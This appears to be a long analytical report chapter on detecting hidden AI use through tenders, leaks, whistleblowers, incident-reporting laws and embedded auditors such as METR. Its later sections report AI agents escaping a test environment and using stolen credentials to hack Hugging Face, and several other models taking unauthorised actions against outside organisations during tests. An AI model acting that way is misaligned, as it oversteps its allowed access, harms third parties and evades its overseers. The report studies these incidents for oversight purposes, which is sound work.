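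Documents can also disappear after publication. Because the RFPs in the 2026 study are sensitive and no longer available online, Probasco and her colleagues quote from them without citing individual documents, though they invite readers to contact them with questions about sources. The notices may have been removed in a routine clean-up after the deadlines passed, or someone may have decided that they revealed too much. Either way, outsiders can't easily check the translation or the choice of examples against the originals. The 2021 study is easier to check because CSET put its raw contract data online.

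Deleting old notices can create a false trend. If an army publishes 1,000 notices every year and a fifth of the surviving notices disappear each year, a researcher who collects several years of notices on one day will find 1,000 from the latest year, 800 from the year before and 640 from the year before that. This looks like growth of 25% a year, although the programme hasn't grown.

The remedy is for researchers to save every notice when it appears, record the date of collection, and compare only periods in which they collected notices in the same way. They can then also see which notices were later deleted and check whether those have anything in common. If requests for submarine detection disappeared much faster than requests for office software, that would be a clue to what the army considers sensitive.

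### What military writing adds

Doctrine can help explain why an army wants to buy something. Chinese leaders describe the PLA's modernisation as a progression from "mechanisation", meaning modern vehicles and weapons, through "informatisation", meaning networks and data, to "intelligentisation", meaning AI and related technologies. In "intelligentised" warfare, the PLA expects AI to analyse large amounts of data and speed up commanders' decisions. A related concept, "system destruction warfare", aims to paralyse an enemy by striking the sensors, communications and command systems that hold its forces together. These ideas suggest how an otherwise puzzling request for an algorithm that detects changes in a satellite's orbit could fit the PLA's plans.

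Reading such writing well means asking who wrote a text, with what authority, and for whom. An official textbook shows what the institution teaches, while a journal article by one officer may be an attempt to change it. Foreign readers also often rely on intermediaries. Probasco and her colleagues draw on a translated edition of the PLA textbook *Science of Military Strategy*, but they take their descriptions of the PLA's main operational concepts largely from the Pentagon's annual reports on China. The Pentagon has expert readers, but it also has budgets to defend, which could bias its descriptions.

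Doctrine has sometimes been a good guide to what the PLA later asked for. In 2017 a Chinese government plan called for AI to support military command, decision-making and equipment. In 2023 and 2024 the PLA was asking companies for decision-support tools of this kind. A reader could have predicted that direction from the plan alone, but not when any particular tool would arrive or whether it would work.

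The agreement between doctrine and tenders is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because researchers use doctrine to interpret the tenders. When Probasco and her colleagues could not tell whether a request for ocean data was for research, safety or war, they assumed a military or security purpose, partly because China is known to want better surveillance of the sea. That assumption is sensible for an army's purchases, but requests classified this way can't count as independent proof that the doctrine is being carried out.

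Chinese military writing also contains doubts, which deserve attention because an author usually gains little by publicising a weakness. CSET's 2021 study found that some PLA officers had serious reservations about lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Chinese scholars often write about how hard it is to keep military networks secure, in both peace and war. The PLA is also interested in decision-support systems partly because it doesn't trust its own officers' judgement. That distrust makes the army want AI more, so a critical article doesn't necessarily mean that adoption will be slow. Military laboratories were pursuing AI for target recognition and fire control despite the officers' reservations.

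Some military texts are written to influence foreign readers. China says publicly that it always advocates the peaceful use of outer space, yet PLA tenders include requests that could help it track and target satellites, and China has already shown that it can destroy one in orbit. PLA theorists treat shaping foreign perceptions as a form of warfare, so an essay that boasts about AI command systems might be meant to deter, and one that stresses human control might be meant to reassure. Tenders are a useful check on such texts because their writers have to tell suppliers what the military wants to buy.

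Chinese officials have used the phrase "military-civil fusion" less often in public in recent years. McFaul and his co-authors don't know why, but they judge that the underlying goals have stayed the same. A researcher who counted mentions of the phrase would wrongly conclude that the policy was fading, even though private companies were still winning PLA contracts.

### A satellite company's model and the strikes on American bases

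A case from December 2026 shows how much an investigator can learn from a good technical record. Chang Guang Satellite Technology is the Chinese company that operates Jilin-1, a large network of commercial imaging satellites. In July 2025 its researchers published *CGEarthEye* (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a paper about AI models for interpreting the images. *CGEarthEye* reports that the training experiments took 150 days on 16 Nvidia A800 chips and used 15 million satellite images. So there is little doubt about who trained the models, on what hardware and with what data.

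On 3 December 2026 the broadcaster CNBC connected this work with Iran's attacks on American bases in the Middle East. *American chips, Iranian strikes* (Stephen N R, 2026) summarises CNBC's report and the earlier reporting behind it. According to Iranian military documents cited by the *Financial Times*, Iran's Revolutionary Guards agreed in September 2024 to pay about $36.6 million for control of a Chinese-built satellite. The newspaper linked the satellite to surveillance of American installations in Saudi Arabia and Jordan during the war. China's foreign ministry denied the report. In May 2026 the US State Department sanctioned Chang Guang, accusing it of supplying images that supported Iranian operations.

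None of this shows that Iran used Nvidia-trained AI to choose its targets. CNBC said it was unclear whether the model had analysed the images connected with the attacks, and The Defiant's *Nvidia Chips Trained AI for Chinese Satellite Imagery* (2026) notes that the available records do not establish that Iran used the model in the operation.

To complete the chain, someone would have to show that Chang Guang had put the model into regular service, that it processed pictures of the bases, and that Iranian planners received the results and relied on them. The ownership of the satellite also needs explaining. Stephen N R describes it as part of the Jilin-1 network, whereas Duveiller (2026), in *Vers un renseignement spatial accessible à tous ?*, gives its declared owner as Earth Eye, a Chinese company that sells satellites "delivered in orbit". The two descriptions may be compatible, and The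 Space Review reports that the United States sanctioned both companies. But the presence of the model at Chang Guang doesn't establish that it was used with a satellite another firm had sold.

The paper's demonstrations are peaceful. Yi and colleagues tested a model on a district of Shenzhen, where it found about 83% of 253 construction cranes, and used other models to map buildings and new construction. They mention national security surveillance only as one use of the satellite network. Software that finds cranes could probably be adapted to find aircraft or radar sites. But the bases were large and didn't move, so a trained person could have studied the pictures without AI.

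Suppose an analyst thought there was a 50% chance that Chang Guang had a model of this kind, and a 10% chance that Iran had used it if it existed. Multiplying the two gives a 5% probability of use. After reading the paper, the analyst is certain that the model exists, so the probability of use rises to 10%. The estimate has doubled, but Iran still very probably did not use the model.

The documents also don't show whether the researchers' Nvidia processors were exported legally. The United States tightened its restrictions on several Nvidia processors in October 2023, and it is unclear when the researchers acquired theirs. Nvidia told CNBC that it had followed American rules in supplying its Chinese customers.

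Tracking chips and buildings would not have filled the gaps. Sixteen chips are far too few to detect by satellite, and running the trained models takes even less hardware. Yi and colleagues ran their largest one on a single consumer graphics card, which could process more than 5,000 square kilometres of images an hour. They promised to release the code and the trained models. If they did, anyone with such a card could use them without a contract or shipment to trace. To show that Iran did so, an investigator would need evidence from inside the operation, such as a processing log, a message containing the model's results, or testimony from a person who had worked with them.

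## The case for relying on leaks and insiders

An officer who helped choose targets in a war knows whether the team used AI. Satellite images and tenders can't settle that. People who rely on insiders therefore argue that actual use, unlike capability or possession, usually becomes known because someone involved discloses it. In 2026, the accounts of Claude's part in the Maduro raid came from anonymous sources.

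Whistleblower advocates Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that employees of AI companies see the technology's risks before anyone else does. Treaty monitors might also need insiders. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes banning some research into better algorithms and using interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance, since satellite images wouldn't reveal a few researchers working on a new idea.

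An insider can also reveal whether people follow the written rules. An army may require an analyst to review every target, but only the analyst knows how long the review took.

### Israel's Lavender system

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with its sister publication Local Call, draws on the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and been directly involved in using AI to generate targets. They described software called Lavender, which analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looked for other people who shared them. Anyone who scored above a threshold became a potential target.

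Four of the officers said Lavender had marked about 37,000 people. One of them, a senior officer the magazine calls B., said this was the peak and that the number changed whenever the army moved the threshold.

According to the officers, about two weeks into the war intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that 90% had links to Hamas. The army then let officers treat Lavender's list as an order. B. spent about 20 seconds on each name, checking only that the target was a man. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked person came home, so the air force could bomb the house. Two sources said the army allowed strikes that would kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

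A 10% error rate on 37,000 names would mean about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. But that rate applies only to the threshold in force when the sample was taken. B. said officers attacked at a lower threshold on days when they ran short of targets, and that a broader definition of a Hamas operative included police and civil-defence workers. The error rate on those days was presumably higher.

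The Israeli army disputes much of this. In its reply to the *Guardian*, which had also received the officers' accounts, the IDF described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said it was not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It added that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike.

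Some of this conflict is between rules and practice, since the army can require an independent examination that officers spend 20 seconds on. But the two accounts contradict each other on whether the army had predictive software at all, and on this point the reporters had evidence beyond testimony. They obtained footage and slides from a 2023 lecture in which the head of an AI centre in Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, described a machine that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. The lecturer said it had helped to identify Hamas missile commanders in May 2021, and stressed that humans make the final decisions.

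The lecture makes the army's flat denial hard to believe. It doesn't prove that officers approved the machine's choices without thinking, or that the machine was Lavender, which the magazine's sources said the army had developed for the later war.

The officers' accounts also differ on timing. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two, but others said the approval to rely on Lavender's list came about two weeks in. Another said the tens of thousands of names went into the tracking software a few weeks after that. The officers may have served in different units and remembered different things, but the discrepancy makes it very hard to estimate how many strikes depended on Lavender.

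Fortune (2024) could not verify the accounts of the unnamed officers. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence research institute, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the army opens its systems. After earlier reports about a system that selects buildings, its author had argued that such software played a limited role in targeting, but now acknowledges that the Lavender reports challenged many assumptions.

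The army therefore very likely had software that scored people, and some officers likely relied on it heavily early in the war. The number of people who died because of it is much less certain.

### The Clearview records

Clearview AI is an American company whose software compares a photograph of a face with more than 3 billion images the company copied from websites such as Facebook and LinkedIn. It has never disclosed which organisations have used the software. In 2021 BuzzFeed News published an investigation based on records of Clearview searches from 2018 to February 2020, provided by a source who feared retribution. The records listed almost 340,000 searches by people at 1,803 publicly funded American organisations. The public had not known that most of these organisations were using the software.

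This insider supplied records rather than memories, so the reporters could check the information. They asked every organisation on the list whether its staff had used Clearview.

| Answer | Organisations | Share of list |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed that staff had tested or used it | 337 | 19% |
| Denied any use | 210 | 12% |
| Did not respond | 1,159 | 64% |
| Remainder, presumably other answers | 97 | 5% |

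Officials at 69 organisations first told the reporters that their staff had not used Clearview, then looked further and found that they had. In Chula Vista, California, a police captain insisted that officers couldn't sign up for something like Clearview on their own. A search showed that a few had, and the captain admitted that without the reporters' question "we never would have known about it".

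If those 69 organisations are among the 337 that confirmed use, then 279 initially said no, and about a quarter of them were wrong. The real proportion may be higher, because some of the remaining 210 may not have checked carefully. The sheriff's office in Bergen County, New Jersey, denied using Clearview, although the records, which may be wrong, list more than 7,800 searches there.

Procurement records would have missed much of the use of Clearview's facial recognition software. The company offered free trials to individual officers, who could start searching without a contract or a superior's approval. Employees of US Customs and Border Protection ran nearly 7,500 searches while the agency had no contract. In Alameda, California, police kept using Clearview for at least two months after the city's elected leaders banned facial recognition.

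The records don't show the purpose of every search. Some were demonstrations at trade shows or officers trying the software on colleagues. BuzzFeed News' *Your Local Police Department Might Have Used This Facial Recognition Tool*, the searchable list that accompanied the investigation, warns that a listing doesn't confirm that an organisation used the tool. The reporters found misspelled names and organisations listed in the wrong state, and Clearview neither confirmed nor disputed the data.

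A leak from early 2020 had already contradicted Clearview's public statements. Its chief executive had told BuzzFeed News that the company was concentrating on the United States and Canada, but the leaked documents listed users in 27 countries.

### How long a thousand people can keep a secret

Many people doubt that large secrets exist because "someone would have talked". A simple headcount model turns this into arithmetic. Suppose that *N* people know a secret, that each has a probability *p* of revealing it in any year, and that they decide independently. The probability that at least one of them talks within *t* years is

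1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺᵗ.

If each of 1,000 insiders has a 1 in 2,000 chance of talking each year, the chance of a leak is about 39% in one year and 92% in five. With 50 insiders, it is only 2.5% in one year and 12% in five. Someone hiding a project could therefore make a leak much less likely by telling fewer people. As AI takes over more technical work, a secret project may also need fewer people.

The figure of 1 in 2,000 is invented. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate *p* from three secrets that came out. The first was PRISM, the US National Security Agency (NSA) internet surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The second was the Tuskegee experiment, in which the US Public Health Service withheld treatment from African-American men with syphilis. The third was the FBI's use of unsound forensic science. Grimes assumed that the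 chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each secret came out, and calculated the smallest *p* consistent with that.

| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Yearly chance per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 1 in 244,000 |
| Tuskegee experiment | 6,700 | 25 | 1 in 238,000 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 1 in 4,100 |

Using the lowest of these rates, Grimes calculated that a group could keep the risk of exposure below 5% for five years with about 2,500 members, or for ten years with 1,257. Grimes concluded that secrets shared by 1,000 or more people quickly become untenable. This is surprising given the lowest rate, at which 1,000 insiders have a 2% chance of a leak within five years. At the highest rate, the chance is 71%.

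How much an analyst can infer from silence depends heavily on which rate in that range is right. Suppose an analyst initially sees a 50% chance that a secret project with 1,000 insiders exists, then hears nothing for five years. At the lowest rate the probability barely changes, while at the highest it falls to 23%.

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that all three secrets came out and nobody can count the secrets that didn't. If only one in 10 secrets like PRISM came out within six years, the chance of exposure in that time would be 10% instead of 50%, and the estimate of *p* would fall by about 85%. Grimes accepts that using exposed cases may bias the estimate upwards, but thinks cautious choices elsewhere more than offset this.

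The most important of those choices is the number of people. Grimes counted all 30,000 NSA employees as knowing about PRISM, while acknowledging that far fewer probably did. If only 300 knew, *p* would be 100 times higher, or about 1 in 2,400. The two errors have opposite effects, and nobody knows which is larger.

Hagen also points out that the people who exposed the three secrets were not conspirators. Frederic Whitehurst, for example, reported misconduct at the FBI's laboratory without having taken part in it. The chance of exposure may therefore depend on how many people are in a position to notice, and they are even harder to count than the participants.

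Grimes's equations also had problems. Critics in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) attacked the mathematics and the input values. In the original paper, the probability that a secret had already come out could fall as the people who knew it died, which is impossible. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed this for groups that change in size, and the figures for groups of constant size were unaffected.

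The headcount model is still useful for comparing projects. Other things being equal, a secret with 1,000 insiders is much more likely to leak than one with 50. But no one has measured *p* well enough to say that a particular AI project would have leaked by now.

An insider can also report a secret without exposing it. Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to superiors between 1992 and 1997, but the FBI scandal became public only in 1998. An employee who reports a hidden AI system to a manager may have no more effect.

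### Judging an insider's account

Insiders have motives, which a reporter often knows better than the reader does. B. agreed to be interviewed partly out of a belief that the killing in Gaza would make Israelis less safe in the long run. That belief is a reason to speak honestly, but it could also lead someone to emphasise the worst. However, people who approve of a practice have little reason to invent it, and B. also defended Lavender, saying that it had "proven itself" and was more trustworthy than a grieving soldier. Another officer argued that checking every junior target would waste time in a war.

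The number of sources matters less than whether anyone can check what they provide. One person supplied the Clearview records, but hundreds of organisations then confirmed parts of them. Six officers described Lavender, but readers can't tell how independent their accounts were, and colleagues can repeat the same rumour.

A government or company can also plant a story. An army might want a rival to think the army's targeting system is better than it is. A company seeking investors might welcome an "insider" describing an astonishing unreleased model. To test a leak, reporters can look for documents, details that embarrass the suspected source, and confirmation from people with opposing interests. False reports that pass these checks end up in the counts that forecasters use to calculate base rates.

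Even an honest insider may know only one part of a system. In the Lavender investigation, B. could describe how officers approved names, but someone else, who had worked with the data science team, revealed that the training data included civil-defence workers. Hagen cites Fletcher Prouty, a liaison between the American military and the CIA in the early 1960s, on how planners divided secret projects so that no single leak could reveal too much. An AI programme organised this way could have thousands of staff, only a few dozen of whom know what it is for.

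The headcount model is least reliable in countries where leaking can be deadly. All three of Grimes's cases come from the United States, where a whistleblower may lose a career or face prosecution but can usually find a newspaper willing to publish. In a state that executes people for leaking military secrets, *p* could be many times lower, and fewer journalists would dare to print the story. Leaks therefore overrepresent the armies and police forces of relatively open societies. For example, a count of leaks might show far more use of AI in targeting by Israel than by China, partly because Israeli officers can talk to Israeli reporters.

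### Legal protection and the OpenAI dismissals

Whistleblower laws generally protect people who report illegal activity, but a company's secret use of a powerful model may be legal. An employee who reveals it could lose their job and a large amount of money. Sayidali and colleagues describe how Daniel Kokotajlo, then an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June of that year, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter complaining that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns.

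Late amendments to California's AI safety law narrowed the group of people who qualify for its whistleblower protections, according to Winshell (2025) in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to strengthen proposed federal protections. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that in September, Republican senators blocked attempts to speed up two AI safety bills. Companies and the White House agreed on voluntary measures instead.

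The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge whether a company has punished someone for speaking. It began with an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which a group of its AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated at OpenAI's request and published a detailed report in late August.

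OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni by early October. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. On 9 October OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust", saying an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details.

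Korbak said he was told he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

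Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule so strict, or so vague, that it made ordinary work with an outside evaluator risky. An outsider would need to see the policy and the messages to judge. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argues that the episode shows that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. METR's report is a partial counterexample, although METR could investigate only because OpenAI had given it access.

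*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at the end of October to protect whistleblowers. Three researchers whom OpenAI had fired feared that the company's communications about their dismissals had already made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. If they are right, silence from OpenAI's staff is now weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, even if the company had a good reason to fire them.

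## The case for compulsory disclosure, incident reports and resident auditors

If the public learns about hidden uses of AI only when an employee takes a personal risk, it will often learn late or not at all. Supporters of compulsory disclosure would instead make companies and agencies report their use of AI, and have someone with access check the reports.

The argument is most persuasive for internal deployment, a developer's own use of a model it has not released. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, argue that nobody can confidently tell from public evidence how a company uses such a model or how risky that use is. Satellite images can't show which model a data centre runs, and developers don't publish tenders to use their own software.

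*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack abilities, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Anyone who judged Anthropic by its public models in those weeks would have underestimated what it had. Anthropic chose to announce this model, but if a developer never announces one, outsiders can't measure the delay. Stix and colleagues expect developers to keep a growing number of advanced systems in-house, possibly for their whole working lives.

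Stix and colleagues propose that developers write a system card, a document describing a model's abilities, tests and safeguards, before their own staff start using the model. Developers would share the card with selected employees and government agencies, and the government might offer energy supplies and better security in return. Stix and colleagues also examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union, and found that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than a public release. Regulators may therefore already have some authority over internal use.

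### Who must report what, and how soon

By late 2026, California, New York and the EU had all adopted rules that cover developers' internal use of their own AI models. Maheshwari and colleagues interpret all three sets of rules as requiring leading developers to plan for the risks of this use and to write reports on them. As originally adopted, the rules set different deadlines for reporting a serious incident.

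| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who reports | Developers of frontier models | Large developers of frontier models | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
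| Main recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The state, with a new office in its financial regulator | The EU's AI Office |

The European code gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act itself requires companies to report serious incidents without undue delay.

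SB 53 also requires the largest developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set themselves. Even three months is long compared with Mythos Preview's six-week internal phase. A six-week phase that starts at a random point in a 13-week reporting cycle has a 7/13, or 54%, chance of ending before the next summary is due.

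The public won't see these summaries. California exempts them and the incident reports from its public-records law, although from 2027 the state is to publish an anonymised annual overview of incidents. Developers do have to publish their general safety plans and a report on each new frontier model they release. Maheshwari and colleagues likewise intend some details in their proposed reports, such as signs of a threat from a company's own staff, mainly for regulators. Withholding this information is reasonable because a public list of weak points would help an attacker, but it leaves forecasters without the best official record of internal deployment.

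The federal government has gone further and kept the rules themselves secret. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to create a review process for frontier models, and in August leading AI companies agreed to it at the White House. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that developers can voluntarily hand over a model for up to 30 days before release. The administration does not plan to publish the framework. The public doesn't know which models it covers or who the "trusted partners" with early access are, and officials may classify the tests that decide whether a model qualifies.

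Some secrecy about the tests is defensible, because a developer that knew them could train a model to stay just under the threshold. But Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy non-profit, objected: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." When a company releases a model without mentioning a review, outsiders can't tell whether the company skipped the review, the model passed it, or the model never qualified for one.

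The framework reportedly covers models that are almost ready to launch, so its review would come too late for most internal use and would miss any model that a developer never meant to release. But Nolan notes that the company's employees would reportedly have only limited access to the model during the 30-day review, which would at least restrict internal use for that time.

### What auditors found in governments' own lists

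Governments have been listing their own AI systems for several years, and auditors have checked some of these lists. American federal agencies publish annual inventories of their AI uses. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported that 20 of the 23 civilian agencies it examined had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses. Only five of the 20 had given complete information about every use, while the other 15 inventories had gaps or errors.

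In February 2024 the GAO examined the two cybersecurity uses in the Department of Homeland Security's AI inventory and found that one was not AI. The department's review process didn't check whether entries were AI. Two entries are too few to estimate a general false-positive rate, but the error shows that self-reports can overcount as well as undercount.

Omissions are harder to find because an auditor has to discover something the agency didn't write down. An earlier GAO study of facial recognition, from 2021, shows this better than the inventory audits do. Fourteen federal agencies said they used systems owned by others, such as state police forces or private companies, for criminal investigations. Thirteen of them didn't have up-to-date information about which systems their employees were using. One agency told the auditors that its staff used no such systems, then polled them and learned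 that they had run more than 1,000 searches.

The police departments that wrongly denied using Clearview made the same mistake. An organisation can't disclose what it doesn't know, but a legal duty to report can make someone ask, which is how that agency found its 1,000 searches.

The American inventories also omit a great deal by design. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies don't have to list their individual uses, so a forecaster can't tell from the inventories whether the military uses AI to select targets.

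Britain's central register has been even sparser. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, public bodies publish a record of each algorithmic tool that affects the public, and the government made this compulsory for its departments in February 2024. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records on the register in January 2025. When the National Audit Office surveyed 87 government bodies in autumn 2023, 37% (about 32) said they had already deployed AI, typically for one or two uses each, and many others were testing or planning it.

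The two counts aren't directly comparable, because the register also covers tools that aren't AI and some of the surveyed uses didn't have to be on it. Still, more than a year after the survey, the register held only 33 records, which suggests that many tools were missing. The requirement was a government policy with no fines for departments that ignored it, so it is a poor test of what a strictly enforced law could do.

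### What makes a company disclose an incident

Public incident databases rely mainly on information from outside the firms that build or use AI. The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project, lets anyone submit a report of harm or near-harm involving AI. Its editors check each submission and group all the articles about one event under a single number. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that relies more on software to scan the world's news for likely incidents and group the articles.

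Both methods find events that journalists have covered. They will usually miss faults that engineers fixed quietly, complaints that companies settled in private, and military system errors where the victims never knew AI was involved. Automated scanning can also mistake an article about a possible danger for a report of a real event.

Databases can count even a well-documented case differently. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests in July 2026. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Nolan reports that the institute said the actions stemmed from a few connected behaviours and were not 19 separate incidents. A database could reasonably count one incident, two or 19. A forecaster who combined databases without checking would get a number that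 depended partly on how each database's editors count incidents.

Other disclosures in 2026 suggest what brings such events to light. After OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reported at the end of the month that its models had entered outside organisations' systems during tests. It had disclosed four such incidents by its September assessment. A week after Anthropic's first disclosure, it became public that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had gained unintended internet access during a test and entered another company's system. *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies.

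In all of these incidents, evidence existed outside the developer, which isn't true of many hidden deployments. Every intrusion had a victim who might notice it. In Meta's case, a contractor, Irregular, had misconfigured the test and described the error as the same type that Anthropic had just disclosed. A company is much less likely to keep a secret when a victim or a contractor could reveal it first.

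The sequence also suggests that one disclosure leads other organisations to search their records. By the end of August, METR, which had investigated the OpenAI incident, had scanned its own tests for similar behaviour. The initial scan found no evidence of agents hacking third parties (METR, 2026). That is mildly reassuring, but readers can't tell how much weight to give it without knowing how likely the scan was to catch a real case.

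Disclosure can also come long after the behaviour. OpenAI's researchers traced the Hugging Face incident back to early May, about two months or more before the company disclosed it. The agents were testing an unreleased model, so the disclosure also gave the public a rare look at internal deployment.

Existing law probably did not compel most of these disclosures. SB 53's definition of a "critical safety incident" mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. A model that enters a company's servers during a badly configured test and injures nobody would usually fall outside this definition. The European category of serious cybersecurity breaches might fit such a case better. Legislators who want near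 misses reported will have to write rules that include them.

### METR inside Anthropic

A resident auditor works inside the company and doesn't have to wait for an incident. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving METR staff "employee-like access". It reasoned that publishing some safety-relevant material would help malicious actors or competitors, but that outsiders could examine the material and publish their conclusions.

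EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees have company equipment, desks and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require redactions within categories agreed in advance, but it decides what belongs in those categories.

This improves on the earlier terms, under which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from an internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed no conclusions. But a reader of several such reviews could not have known whether companies had blocked others.

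METR's work at Anthropic also shows that an audit can find weaknesses in a self-report. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that a section of Anthropic's February risk report, on the risks of letting AI automate research and development, did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the section relied on a staff survey whose small sample and framing made it weak evidence.

The public version of the next report, in August, stated that AI was making Anthropic's research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. There, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one indicator implied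 a factor of 1.97. The public wording matched Anthropic's best guess but omitted how close that guess was to two.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An outsider with only the public version would have had much less reason to suspect this.

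On the same day, METR published its own estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at the company for just over eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's work. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

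METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores. Since October 2025 the index had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Even with extensive access, METR's estimate depended a good deal on the method.

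METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't judge most of the reasoning for themselves. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was still free to state its main conclusions about risk and to describe what kinds of evidence were missing.

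In March, by contrast, METR (2026) had found only five redactions in an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It judged that publishing those passages would have done Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk. The heavier redactions in November are probably due to the subject. A developer's rivals would most like to have the data that best show how quickly it is advancing. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter, but other researchers could have compared METR's interpretation with their own.

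### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026 Sam Altman promised independent evaluators similar employee-like access to OpenAI. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each has a defined task. METR, for example, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

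Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its own.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Broad access, similar to the company's own risk assessors | Six people for four months, testing four claims about whether models work covertly against their developers | Six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests of model alignment |
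| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings | Two reports, including limits and unanswered questions | Control of its own report, but nothing about internal-only models |
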